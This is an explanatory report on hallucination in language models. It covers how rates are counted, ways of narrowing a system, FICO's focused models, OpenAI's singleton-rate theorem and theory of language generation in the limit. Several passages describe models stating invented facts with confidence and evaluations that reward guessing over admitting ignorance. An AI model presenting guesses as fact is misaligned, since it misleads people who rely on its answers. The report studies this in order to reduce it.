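# Hallucination in narrow and general language models: how far restricting scope helps, and why people still check the output

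## What is a hallucination, and what makes a language model narrow?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, and people use them to draft letters, summarise reports and answer questions about law or medicine. Sometimes the text includes a court case that never existed or a dose that appears in no manual, written in the same style as the rest. People usually call such a statement a hallucination.

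People often try to reduce hallucination by narrowing the system. A company might pick a smaller model, train one on a single field, or let it answer only from a fixed set of documents. Whether this helps depends on what the company has narrowed and which errors it counts as hallucinations. People who argue about whether narrowing helps often mean different things by "narrow" and "hallucination".

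### How a false sentence comes out fluent

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that determine what output the model gives for each input. A small model has around a billion parameters, and a large one has hundreds of billions or more. Developers start with random values for the parameters and run the model over an enormous body of text. At each point in the text, the model predicts the next word (strictly a token, which is a word or a piece of one). The training software compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. This process, called next-word training or pre-training, produces a base model, which continues text well but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples or on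 people's ratings of answers.

A language model stores facts in its parameters as a by-product of learning to predict the next word, because the fact helps predict what follows "the capital of France is". *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, points out that pre-training also absorbs the mistakes and outdated information in the training text, and stops at a fixed cutoff date.

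When someone asks a question, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word. The software selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, without looking up any facts. Suppose the question is about the maximum dose of a rarely used drug. The model's training text contains many sentences in which "the maximum daily dose is" precedes a number and a unit, but few of them are about this drug. For a common drug, nearly all the probability may fall on the right number, but for a rare one it may be spread over a dozen numbers, and the software still picks one. The resulting sentence is as grammatical as one about a common drug, because the model learned the grammar from all those sentences but could learn the number only from the few about this drug.

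OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong, when asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors. It also gave three wrong titles for his doctoral dissertation. OpenAI attributes such errors partly to the fact that training text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model receives only examples of fluent language, so pre-training rewards fluency directly and truth only to the extent that true sentences are easier to predict.

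### False about the world, or unsupported by the document

OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". This definition works well for closed-book answering, in which the model has no documents and must rely on what it learned in training. It works less well for summarizing a report, because the summary must be judged against the report. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) therefore separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with knowledge about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the material the model received. Another survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), covers both by defining hallucination as content that is factually incorrect or not grounded in the provided context.

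An answer's faithfulness to its source can differ from its factual accuracy. For example, a hospital's formulary (its own list of medicines and rules for using them) might cap paracetamol at 3 grams a day for frail patients, although the usual adult limit is 4. A pharmacist pastes in the page and asks the model for the hospital's limit for such a patient. If the model answers "4 grams", it repeats a figure found in many reference books but contradicts the page. If the page has a misprint, 30 grams, and the model copies it, the answer is faithful to the page but could kill someone. A reviewer who compares answers only with the page will catch the first error, which looks harmless, and miss the second.

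In this report, a hallucination is a plausible statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by the sources it was given. "I am not sure, but it may be 4 grams" is not a hallucination, even if it is wrong, because the reader can see that it is a guess.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) finds several overlapping schemes in use and no unified framework. Some researchers also count claims that nobody can verify, or claims that exaggerate a real finding. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, measured unverifiable claims, overclaiming and fabricated citations separately, and found almost no correlation between most of their measures. A model can therefore do well on one kind of hallucination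 and badly on another. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 healthcare sources, did not pool their numbers, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently.

### One model, three hallucination rates

Even when everyone agrees on what a hallucination is, the hallucination rate depends on which responses are counted in the total. Suppose a model receives 100 questions about medicines. It answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines the other 30 with some version of "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. Its hallucination rate is 10% of all responses (10 out of 100), 14% of attempted answers (10 out of 70) or 25% of responses that were not correct (10 out of 40).

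All three figures are legitimate, and published papers use all three. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all questions and reports wrong answers divided by attempted questions as a separate error rate. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 factual questions, divide wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, including partly correct answers and refusals. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a medical test, likewise reports the share of incorrect responses in which the model did not refuse.

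OpenAI's article compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It uses "hallucination" to mean the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. The table shows the article's figures alongside the invented example, and the last two columns are calculated from the first three.

| Model | Right | Wrong (share of all) | Declined | Wrong, share of attempted | Wrong, share of not correct |
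|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60% | 10% | 30% | 14% | 25% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 99% |

Across all questions, o4-mini gives almost three times as many wrong answers as gpt-5-thinking-mini. More than half of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini does give are still wrong. The improvement is real, but most of it comes from declining to answer more often, as the newer model got slightly fewer questions right.

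A hallucination rate that divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly can rise even when the share of wrong answers stays the same, because the denominator shrinks as a model gets more right. In the 2025 results of Jackson and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%, which means it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a later edition of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly with a net score (right minus wrong) of 46, which also implies about 22% wrong. Yet its hallucination rate by the test's own formula comes to roughly 69%. The later edition dropped questions that had become too easy, so these figures can't be used to rank the two models.

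The best denominator depends on the user. A nurse who acts on whatever answer appears needs errors as a share of attempted answers. A hospital that wants to know how many errors to expect per thousand queries needs errors as a share of all questions. A developer can use errors as a share of responses that were not correct to measure how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it lacks the right one, but this rate is a poor guide to how often it lacks the right one.

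A longer answer may also contain many claims, so the hallucination rate depends on whether claims or answers are counted. Abu Ahmad and colleagues asked models for 200-word paragraphs, and their software extracted a median of 19 claims per paragraph. If every paragraph had 19 claims and exactly one was false, about 5% of claims would be false, but 100% of answers would contain a hallucination. A published rate is close to useless without its denominator, and rates with different denominators aren't directly comparable.

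### Five ways to narrow a system

A language model system is narrow when its builders restrict its scope, which is the range of questions, facts, tasks and outputs that they designed it to handle or allow it to handle. They can restrict it in at least five ways. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example is planning an assistant for questions about medicines. It begins with a large general model, which learned from broad text and accepts almost any request. A nurse can ask it for the dose of an antibiotic, a limerick or a legal opinion.

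The hospital could first replace the large model with a smaller one, which has 7 billion parameters and runs on the hospital's own computers. The smaller model can store fewer facts, but it still writes limericks because nobody has restricted what it learned about or what people may ask.

Next, the engineers continue training the small model on pharmacology textbooks and drug leaflets. This is called domain fine-tuning, and it adds to or changes what the model learned earlier without erasing it. A more drastic option is to train a new model from scratch on medical text alone.

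So far the assistant answers closed-book. To restrict its sources, the hospital connects it to the formulary. A search program finds the relevant pages and gives them to the model with the question and an instruction to answer only from those pages. This is called grounding, and when software fetches the documents afresh for each question, it is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A person can now check each answer against the retrieved text, provided that the search found the right page.

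The hospital can also restrict the task and the form of the output. The assistant then fills in four boxes instead of holding a conversation: drug, dose, route and frequency. If the drug box accepts only names from the hospital's list, the assistant cannot invent a drug, but it can still choose the wrong one or enter the wrong dose.

The last restriction is on which questions reach the model. A filter blocks everything except adult dosing questions about drugs in the formulary, so a nurse who asks about a child, or about a drug the hospital does not stock, gets a refusal. This leaves the model itself unchanged. The filter can also misjudge a question, which is a separate problem.

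The hospital took these steps in one order, but it could have taken any of them alone. For example, it could have kept the largest model on the market and still confined it to the formulary, the four boxes and adult doses. A small model can also be entirely general. The models whose sizes Şenol lists range from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, and none of them specialises in one field. Abu Ahmad and colleagues tested Tulu 2 and its science-trained descendant SciTulu, each at 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, so all four combinations of small or large with general or specialised exist. A system is narrow if it has any of the five restrictions, so calling it narrow tells the reader little without saying which ones it has.

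### The case for "focused" models

Several software companies sell or recommend narrowing a model as a cure for hallucination. IBM's *AI misinformation* lists smaller models among the ways to reduce inaccurate output. Red Hat, which sells business software, blames hallucination mainly on a lack of training in the relevant field and advises domain fine-tuning, which restricts the training data rather than the model's size.

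Scott Zoldi, chief analytics officer at FICO, the American analytics company best known for its credit score, goes further than either. In FICO's *Worried about Gen AI Hallucinations?* he argues that hallucination starts in pre-training. When the training text includes little about a topic, the model may infer from noise, and most models have no check to stop them from answering anyway. He also distrusts retrieval, because he thinks inserted documents can disturb relationships the model learned earlier. He proposes a "focused language model", a small model that a company builds from scratch on a controlled body of text about one domain and then trains for one task.

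FICO describes the procedure for a bank that must deal fairly with customers in financial hardship. Experts at the bank define the task and supply examples of right and wrong treatment. Data scientists expand hundreds of these examples into millions of synthetic ones and train the model on them. Bank staff also help write "knowledge anchors", which are approved answers to the questions the model is meant to answer. There may be a hundred anchors or more than a thousand. A second model measures how close each question and response is to the anchors and gives a trust score from 1 to 999. The bank sets the lowest score it will accept.

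FICO's texts differ on how much this achieves. Zoldi (2026) calls focused models a "hallucination-free" foundation for decisions, but in its more careful product release of September 2025, FICO speaks of helping to "mitigate" and "reduce" hallucinations. The trust score fits the careful version better, since a risk score is useful only if some risk remains. Zoldi acknowledges the remaining risk in Finextra's *How to Avoid GenAI Hallucinations*, where he writes that companies need additional models to monitor hallucinations and limit the harm, and that a low trust score means a high risk.

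He also advises firms to settle in company policy how staff will use the output and "then validate everything" (quoted in Edwards, 2024, *Getting a Handle on AI Hallucinations*). The advice is for firms that do not build their own focused model. That probably doesn't mean firms with one can skip the checking, since FICO supplies its own focused model with a score for doubtful answers.

All this is a vendor's account of its own product. The gains reported in the September 2025 release, 38% in "compliance adherence" and more than 35% in transaction analysis, are not hallucination rates. Zoldi does cite a rate of up to 79% for general reasoning models, but he does not name the test or the denominator. A focused model is also smaller, trained on restricted text and limited to a restricted task, and the trust score can screen out unsuitable questions, so even a well-measured success would not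 show which restriction was responsible. Researchers have tested one part of the assumption, specialised training, with mixed results. Abu Ahmad and colleagues found science-trained models less reliable overall than the general models they came from, although the accuracy of individual claims varied between model families.

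## Why would a model that covers less invent less?

Zoldi argues for focused models on the assumption that a model invents most where its training text covers a topic least. Two bodies of mathematical theory examine versions of this idea. One treats a false answer as a failure to separate true statements from false ones, and relates a model's error rate to how often each fact appears in its training data. The other concerns whether a program that learns only from valid examples can produce every valid output and no invalid ones. Both give some support for narrowing, but of a more specific kind than making a model smaller or limiting it to one field.

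### Sorting true statements from false ones

OpenAI's paper, by Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, begins with a task they call Is-It-Valid. A classifier, which is a program that sorts items into categories, has to label plausible statements as "valid" or "error". Half are valid statements from the training data, and the other half are errors picked at random from all the plausible errors.

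A classifier can learn to accept "Greetings" and reject "Greatings" because correct spelling follows patterns. Strangers' birthdays don't, so if one statement gives a stranger's birthday as 1 April and another gives a different stranger's as 29 August, a classifier with no record of either person can't tell whether either statement is correct.

Any language model can serve as a classifier for this deck, because it assigns a probability to every statement. We label a statement "valid" if its probability is above some threshold and "error" if it isn't. OpenAI sets the threshold at 1 divided by the number of possible errors. It then proves that a model which sorts the deck badly must also produce errors when it writes:

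error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The error rate is the share of the base model's outputs that are errors. The misclassification rate is the share of cards that the threshold labels wrongly. The fraction in brackets is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays.

The last term, δ (delta), measures calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often things happen. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Taken together, the statements whose probability is above the threshold make up some share of the training distribution and some share of the model's output, and δ is the difference between those two shares.

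The formula doubles the misclassification rate because each of the two ways of mislabelling a card affects only half the deck. If an error is labelled "valid", its probability is above the threshold, so the model produces it at least that often. If a valid statement is labelled "error", the model has given it too little probability. Some of the missing probability may be on other valid statements below the threshold, some may reflect poor calibration, and the rest goes to errors. The formula subtracts two corrections to account for the first two possibilities.

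If the threshold mislabels 5% of the cards and the corrections are negligible, at least 10% of the model's outputs are errors. For birthdays that the training data never mention, sorting is no better than chance, so close to 50% of the cards are mislabeled and nearly every date the model gives is wrong.

The bound is useful only if δ is small, and OpenAI argues that ordinary pre-training makes it small. If δ were large, someone could improve the model's predictions by multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by the same factor and rescaling the rest. Training adjusts the model until no simple improvements like this remain. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 fit the argument. On multiple-choice questions, the base model was well calibrated, and it was less well calibrated after further training.

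OpenAI's proof covers any program that developers fit to the distribution of a body of text, however the program produces its sentences. It therefore does not depend on the model writing one word at a time, which people sometimes blame for hallucination because a model that has begun "Adam Kalai was born on" has to finish the sentence somehow.

### Facts that appear only once

OpenAI applies the bound to what it calls arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. The important quantity is the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the data. Suppose a training set mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's four times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of three other people once each. The singleton rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%.

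A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the singleton rate to estimate how likely the next example is to be new. If 30% of the examples so far have appeared only once, there is roughly a 30% chance that the next one will be new. So a data set in which many facts appear only once is probably missing many others.

The errors counted in the theorem are about people who never appeared in the training data. The singletons only indicate how often such people will come up, and the model can still get those one-off facts right, because it can memorise a birthday from a single mention. When an unseen person comes up, a calibrated model still gives a date about as often as the training data would. It has no information about which date is right, so the date it gives is wrong 364 times out of 365 (ignoring leap years).

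For birthdays, with N training examples, OpenAI proves that the following holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 2/364 is the ratio of the two acceptable responses, the right date and "I don't know", to the 364 wrong dates. The next term, where ln is the natural logarithm, allows for chance in which examples ended up in the data, and it shrinks as N grows. OpenAI also describes a perfectly calibrated algorithm that does about as well as the bound permits. It memorises every answer it has seen and picks a random date for everyone else. With the same 99% probability, its error rate is at most 364/365 of the singleton rate, plus 13/√N. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version in *Nature*, proves both results with the same constants.

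With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the 2/364 term is 0.55 percentage points and the allowance for luck is 1.46, about 2 points together. If the singleton rate is 20%, at least 18% of the model's responses must be wrong. If it is 1%, the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no minimum error rate, and the memorising algorithm is wrong at most about 1.1% of the time. The table adds results for two smaller training sets, calculated from the same formulas.

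| Training examples | Singleton rate | Errors that calibration forces | Most errors by the memorising algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20% | at least 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 100 million | 1% | none | 1.1% |
| 1 million | 20% | at least 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 1 million | 1% | none | 2.3% |
| 100,000 | 20% | none | 24.1% |
| 100,000 | 1% | none | 5.1% |

The smaller training sets are closer to what a company might have for one narrow field. At 100,000 examples, the forced error rate falls to zero even when a fifth of them are singletons, but only because the allowance for luck has grown to about 33 percentage points. The model is still missing just as many facts, but the proof is now too loose to show that the model must make errors.

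A narrow model has less reason to invent when it covers a limited set of facts that the training text repeats many times. If a hospital stocks 500 medicines and the training text describes each one hundreds of times, the singleton rate is close to zero and calibration no longer leads the model to err. This doesn't guarantee correct answers, because the low ceilings in the table are for an algorithm that memorises perfectly, and a real model may confuse two medicines it has read about hundreds of times. However, OpenAI observes that large models seldom err on facts that come up often, such as Einstein's birthday.

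A narrow subject can also have a high singleton rate. An archive of case reports about one rare disease covers far less than an encyclopaedia, but almost every patient in it appears only once. A company that trained a model on the archive would narrow the subject but make the problem worse. Under the theorem, restricting the subject helps only if its facts recur in the training data.

The number of parameters doesn't appear in the theorem, because the lower bound holds for any algorithm that learns from the same examples. A model's design matters for a different kind of error, in which a pattern exists but the model is too weak to capture it. OpenAI's example is an old type of language model that predicted each word from only the previous two. It can't tell whether "completely out of" should be followed by "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" came too many words earlier. If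 the two versions are equally common, the model gets at least half of them wrong, however often they appear in training.

Modern models have weaknesses of this kind too. When OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out letter by letter before answering, counts reliably. Removing facts from the training data would not correct DeepSeek-V3's miscounting. A company that makes its model small as well as specialised may add errors of this sort while removing errors about rare facts.

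### A program that never hallucinates

OpenAI describes a simple program that never hallucinates, as long as its stored answers are correct. It consists of a table of questions and answers, plus a calculator. The program looks up the answer to any question in the table, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and calculates the answer to any well-formed sum, such as 3 + 8. It responds "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI offers it as a counterexample to some researchers' argument that hallucination is inevitable.

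It is also close to useless as a language model. It can't summarise a letter, and it can't answer a question about gold unless the table contains that wording. The bound doesn't constrain it because it is badly calibrated as a model of text. Its δ is very large because it assigns no probability to many things people write about gold.

A less extreme program could write freely about everything in its training data and answer "I don't know" about every person it had no record of. In the birthday example with a 20% singleton rate, it would make no errors. Its δ would be about 20%, which cancels the singleton rate in the formula. Under the theorem, a developer can therefore avoid the errors either by limiting how many unfamiliar facts the model encounters or by making it decline when it encounters one. In its summary of the work, OpenAI holds that hallucinations are avoidable because models can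 abstain, but that no model will reach 100% accuracy because some questions cannot be answered.

### What the birthday theorem takes for granted

The theorem's most important assumption is calibration, without which there is no lower bound. Assistants are usually less well calibrated than the base models they come from, so the theorem accounts for errors in base models. OpenAI separately attributes the persistence of these errors in finished assistants to tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

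The theorem also assumes that the training data contain no errors. OpenAI expects such errors to raise the model's error rate further. They also remove the guarantee for the memorising algorithm, because an algorithm that memorises perfectly would repeat a misprinted paracetamol dose from the formulary every time.

For a narrow system, the assumption most likely to fail is probably that users ask about things in the same proportions as the training data. Suppose a pharmacy assistant has a singleton rate of 1%, but half of users' questions are about medicines launched after its training ended. The 1.1% ceiling no longer applies, and half its answers could be wrong. Restricting the training data helps only if users' questions stay within what the data covers. OpenAI calls this mismatch distribution shift and lists it as a separate cause of error.

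Finally, the theorem assumes that facts are independent and that each can be written in only one way. OpenAI expects more hallucination when facts can be written in several ways. But when facts are related, the singleton rate can overstate how much a model will hallucinate. Doses of related drugs, for example, often follow a rule, such as a fixed number of milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so a model may correctly infer a dose it never saw.

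### Learning what is valid from examples alone

The theory of language generation in the limit is about what any program could learn from examples, leaving probabilities aside. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed it in 2024, building on research into language learning from the 1960s onwards. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings (pieces of text), which we can think of as all the valid outputs.

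Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, describe the setting as a game. An opponent secretly picks a language from a list of candidates that both sides know. On each turn, the opponent shows the program one string from the language, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. The program responds with a string it hasn't been shown. It wins if, after some finite number of turns, every string it produces belongs to the language. The opponent never tells the program when an output is wrong.

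For example, suppose a manufacturer numbers its products 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, but may have skipped one number. The program sees genuine serial numbers and must produce more of them. Producing the skipped number would be a hallucination. The candidates are "no number skipped", "1 skipped", "2 skipped" and so on forever.

The program can win by producing an unseen number above 10 after ten turns, above 1,000 after a thousand turns, and so on. It eventually passes whichever number the manufacturer skipped and never errs again. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some algorithm wins for every list of candidates, even an infinite one, as long as the candidates can be numbered one by one. This surprised researchers because identifying the language is much harder. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown in the 1960s and 1970s that identification is impossible for all but very restricted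 lists.

A program can win this game with very little variety in its output. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, mention a model that only outputs "I am a language model", which is always true. They therefore also require breadth, meaning that after enough examples the program must be able to produce every valid string it hasn't seen, and no invalid ones.

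The serial numbers show why no program can guarantee this. The opponent holds back the number 1 and shows other numbers. If the program never drops 1 from its possible outputs, the opponent never shows it. Then 1 was the skipped number, and the program can always hallucinate it. If the program does drop 1, the opponent immediately shows it and holds back the next number that hasn't appeared. If this continues without end, every number eventually appears, so the manufacturer skipped none. But the program has repeatedly ruled out a valid number, so it never permanently reaches full breadth.

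Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for every list of candidates from which the language can't be identified, even when the examples are random instead of chosen by an opponent. Roughly, if a program could produce exactly the valid strings, someone could identify the language by comparing the program's possible outputs with each candidate, and Gold and Angluin had ruled that out. The proof needs a way to compute whether the program could ever output a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues show that this is possible for any program that writes one token at a time, including today's language models.

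### Why a finite list of possibilities escapes

Suppose instead that everyone knows the manufacturer skipped at most one number, either 7 or 12. The list now has three candidates: none skipped, 7 skipped, or 12 skipped. A program that never outputs 7 or 12 never hallucinates. The examples will eventually include every genuine number. Once they have included 7, 12 or both, whichever are genuine, the program can produce every valid number it hasn't yet seen.

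A finite number of examples can be enough to identify the right language from a finite list of candidates, but when the list is infinite, there is always another number that the language might skip. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a model can achieve breadth without hallucinating for any list from which the language can be identified, which includes every finite list. The chance of failure also shrinks almost exponentially as the number of examples grows.

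This result requires a finite list of possible languages, which a narrow subject doesn't guarantee, so it isn't an argument for narrow models. One manufacturer's serial numbers are a very narrow subject, yet the original version of the game was still impossible to win with breadth. The second version was helped by advance knowledge about which numbers might be missing. Training a model only on cardiology doesn't reduce the possibilities to a finite list either.

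The hospital's drug box from the previous section uses this kind of knowledge. The engineers supplied the list of valid drug names, so the model doesn't need to infer them from examples. But the list only shows whether a name exists.

Examples of invalid output also help. If someone will eventually tell the program which number the manufacturer skipped, it can treat every number as valid until then and end up with full breadth and no errors. Kalavasis and colleagues prove this for every list whose candidates can be numbered. They suggest that people's feedback on bad answers after pre-training could provide such examples to real models, reducing hallucination without narrowing the output.

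### How much breadth has to go

Proving that a program can't have full breadth doesn't establish how much breadth it must give up. With the serial numbers, it gives up very little. After a thousand turns, a program could keep every unseen number above 1,000 as a possible output and leave out only the unseen numbers below that.

For other languages, the loss could be severe. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original algorithm avoids errors by moving to smaller and smaller candidate languages, because it can never verify that the current one is small enough. Kleinberg and Wei measure the remaining output by its density, which is the share of the first n valid strings that the algorithm produces, as n grows without limit. Among the whole numbers, the even numbers have density one half, and the powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, ...) have density zero because they become ever rarer. The original algorithm's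 output can also have density zero. Kleinberg and Wei designed another algorithm that always keeps some fixed positive density and still stops making errors.

Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, put the best guaranteed density at one half. The limit arises mainly because the program and its opponent take turns, and any string the opponent shows first no longer counts for the program. Even a program that knew the language would lose about half the strings this way. If it could produce nine strings per turn, the limit would be nine tenths. By this measure, a program can avoid hallucination in the long run while giving up almost no breadth.

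Density is an average, though, so it can be high even when a model has large gaps. A medical assistant might cover most of medicine but leave out almost everything about one disease. Kleinberg and Wei (2026) also measure coverage region by region, and find that for some lists of candidates, any program that stops making errors must leave large regions almost empty. When strings have positions in two or more dimensions, as they do inside language models, a program that gives the best coverage of one possible language may have to give worse coverage of another. Its designer then has to choose which possible languages matter more.

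If a model must give up breadth to avoid every error, a designer might accept some errors to keep more breadth. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) study this tradeoff in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*. They define the hallucination rate as the long-run share of a program's outputs that are wrong. For any rate, say 10%, they construct a collection of languages for which some algorithm keeps errors to 10% of outputs and no algorithm can do better. These collections are too large for their members to be numbered one by one, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result doesn't apply to them.

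Panigrahi and colleagues also found a collection of languages for which a program gains no breadth even if it is allowed to be wrong on every turn. Every language in the collection contains all the powers of two, along with any selection of other numbers. A program that produces only powers of two is always right, but those numbers have density zero. If the program also tries other numbers, an opponent can make all of those guesses wrong. The opponent alternates between showing the next power of two and showing the smallest other number that neither side has yet named. Whenever the program names one of these other numbers first, the opponent leaves it out of the language. The language still contains a large share of the other numbers, but none of the ones the program guessed.

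One person's birthday reveals nothing about another's, so a model that guesses a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 tries. A developer who stops the model from answering such questions loses almost no correct answers. Where facts follow patterns, as doses of related drugs sometimes do, the same restriction would lose many answers the model could have inferred correctly. The value of narrowing a model therefore depends on the questions it no longer answers as well as the ones it still does.

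### From the theorems to real models

OpenAI's birthday theorem is closer to practice than the other theory. It includes questions, finite training sets and the option of answering "I don't know", and a developer could in principle estimate a singleton rate for a body of text. This is harder than the birthday example suggests, because someone must decide when two sentences state the same fact. The theorem also treats each answer as either right or wrong, so a long biography with one false date is as bad as one with twenty. I trust it as an explanation of why base models make up rare facts, but I would be wary of using it to predict a product's error rate.

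Generation in the limit is much further from practice. It assumes an endless supply of examples, and "eventually" may mean after more text than anyone has written. It also treats every string as valid or invalid regardless of what was asked. Kalavasis and colleagues do not count false statements copied from training data, or miscalculations, as hallucinations, though a hospital would have to deal with both. Still, the impossibility results hold even for programs with unlimited computing power, so a bigger computer or a better architecture won't remove them. More information can remove them, either as a list of valid answers or as feedback on invalid ones.

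The game also differs from real use in who chooses the topic. In the game, the program decides which valid string to produce, so it can keep to safe ones without anyone noticing what it avoids. When a nurse asks for the dose of a particular drug, the nurse has chosen the topic. If the model doesn't cover that drug well, it can give up breadth only by declining to answer.

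## Does it matter how large the model is and how many facts it must learn?

OpenAI's birthday theorem concerns facts that never appeared in the training data, and a larger model has no advantage on those. But models also make mistakes about facts that did appear there, and these depend partly on how much the model can store and how much it has to learn. A company that replaces a large general model with a small specialised one reduces both the model's capacity and the number of facts it must learn. If the new model invents more, the loss of size may have outweighed the benefit of a narrower subject, but the company can't tell from its own results whether this happened.

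### An experiment with every fact on record

*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (Hron, Culp and colleagues, August 2024) reported an experiment at Google DeepMind that varied model size and the number of facts separately. Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary model's training text contained, so a wrong answer might mean that the fact was missing, that the text was wrong, or that the model failed to store the fact. Hron and colleagues removed this uncertainty by training models from scratch only on a knowledge graph, a database in which each fact has a subject, a relation and an object. For example, an entry might link an album to the name of a song through the relation "track".

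They trained models of five sizes, from 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on 1%, 10% or all of the database (about 6.5 million, 65 million or 556 million facts). To test a model, they gave it a subject and a relation and let it complete the object. The hallucination rate is the share of completions that matched none of the objects listed for that subject and relation.

Larger models and models trained for longer hallucinated less when the set of facts stayed the same. Adding facts increased hallucination when the model's size and the number of passes over the data stayed the same. With ordinary text, by contrast, more training data usually makes a model better. Hron and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary text repeats many facts and patterns, so extra text gives a model more practice with them. In the knowledge graph, each entry appears only once and few can be worked out from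 the others, so extra data means more to memorise.

On the smallest set, the largest and longest-trained model still got about 5% of completions wrong for facts it had seen. For facts they hadn't seen, every model got at least 50% wrong.

A model needed 20 or more passes over the data to get close to the lowest error rate for its size, because each fact appeared only once per pass and a few exposures weren't enough to store it reliably. Developers of large models at the time usually made only one or a few passes. The best models were also about ten times larger than the standard recipe recommended for that amount of data. With extra passes, though, models memorised more of the training set and eventually did worse on unseen facts. A company that trains a small model on its own documents faces the same trade-off if most of its facts appear in only one document.

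### Temperature and making fewer claims

Hron and colleagues cut the 5% error rate to about 1.5% by lowering the temperature, which requires no further training. Temperature controls how the software picks each word from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the software picks each word with the probability the model assigned it, and at zero it always picks the most likely word.

Suppose an album has ten songs, and the model gives each real title a probability of about 9.5% and spreads the remaining 5% over invented titles. At a temperature of 1, it produces an invented title about one time in twenty. At a temperature of zero, it never does, but it names the same song every time. Hron and colleagues measured this loss using recall, the share of the correct objects that a model produced at least once in 16 attempts. For this album, recall at temperature zero can't exceed 10%.

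The model stores the same facts at either temperature. Its hallucination rate falls because it makes fewer different claims and keeps to the safest ones. Declining to answer has a similar effect. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested Grok-3 mini, a model that reasons before answering, on OpenAI's SimpleQA questions. In 93% of the cases where a hallucination disappeared when the model spent longer on a question, it had declined to answer instead of getting the answer right.

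### Fewer errors, but harder to detect

Hron and colleagues also trained detectors, programs that classify whether an answer is a hallucination. Some used the finished answer, and others used the model's internal values as it produced each token. The detectors' measured accuracy was highest on the largest models, but this is misleading because a detector that labels every answer as correct would be 95% accurate on a model that is wrong only 5% of the time.

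They therefore looked at how many errors each detector caught and how many of its warnings were correct. By this measure, errors from larger models were harder to detect. Part of the effect may arise simply because larger models make fewer errors. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If half the answers are wrong, 94% of its warnings are correct. If 5% of answers are wrong, only 46% are, although the detector is just as good at telling right from wrong.

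Hron and colleagues argue that their summary score doesn't depend on how often the model is wrong. But the score includes the share of flags that are correct, which depends on the model's error rate. They acknowledge that the imbalance between right and wrong answers strongly affected the detectors and that they did little to correct for it. So their results don't establish that a larger model's remaining errors are more subtle. Either way, as the model improves, a person who checks flagged answers will find that a larger share of them are false alarms.

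### How many facts fit in a small model?

Researchers measure a model's storage in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) counts a founding year between 1500 and 2025 as about 9 bits, because nine yes-or-no questions can pick out one of roughly 500 years.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much models can store by training them on random sequences of tokens. These sequences contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. As the researchers added more sequences, the total amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The capacities they list come from models with fewer than 7 million parameters, so applying the figure to a model with billions is a large extrapolation.

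The estimated capacity is lower for facts written as text. According to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found in earlier experiments that models stored about 2 bits per parameter for facts they saw 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit for facts they saw 100 times. Storing each parameter in 4 bits, a common way to fit a model onto a small computer, reduced the capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

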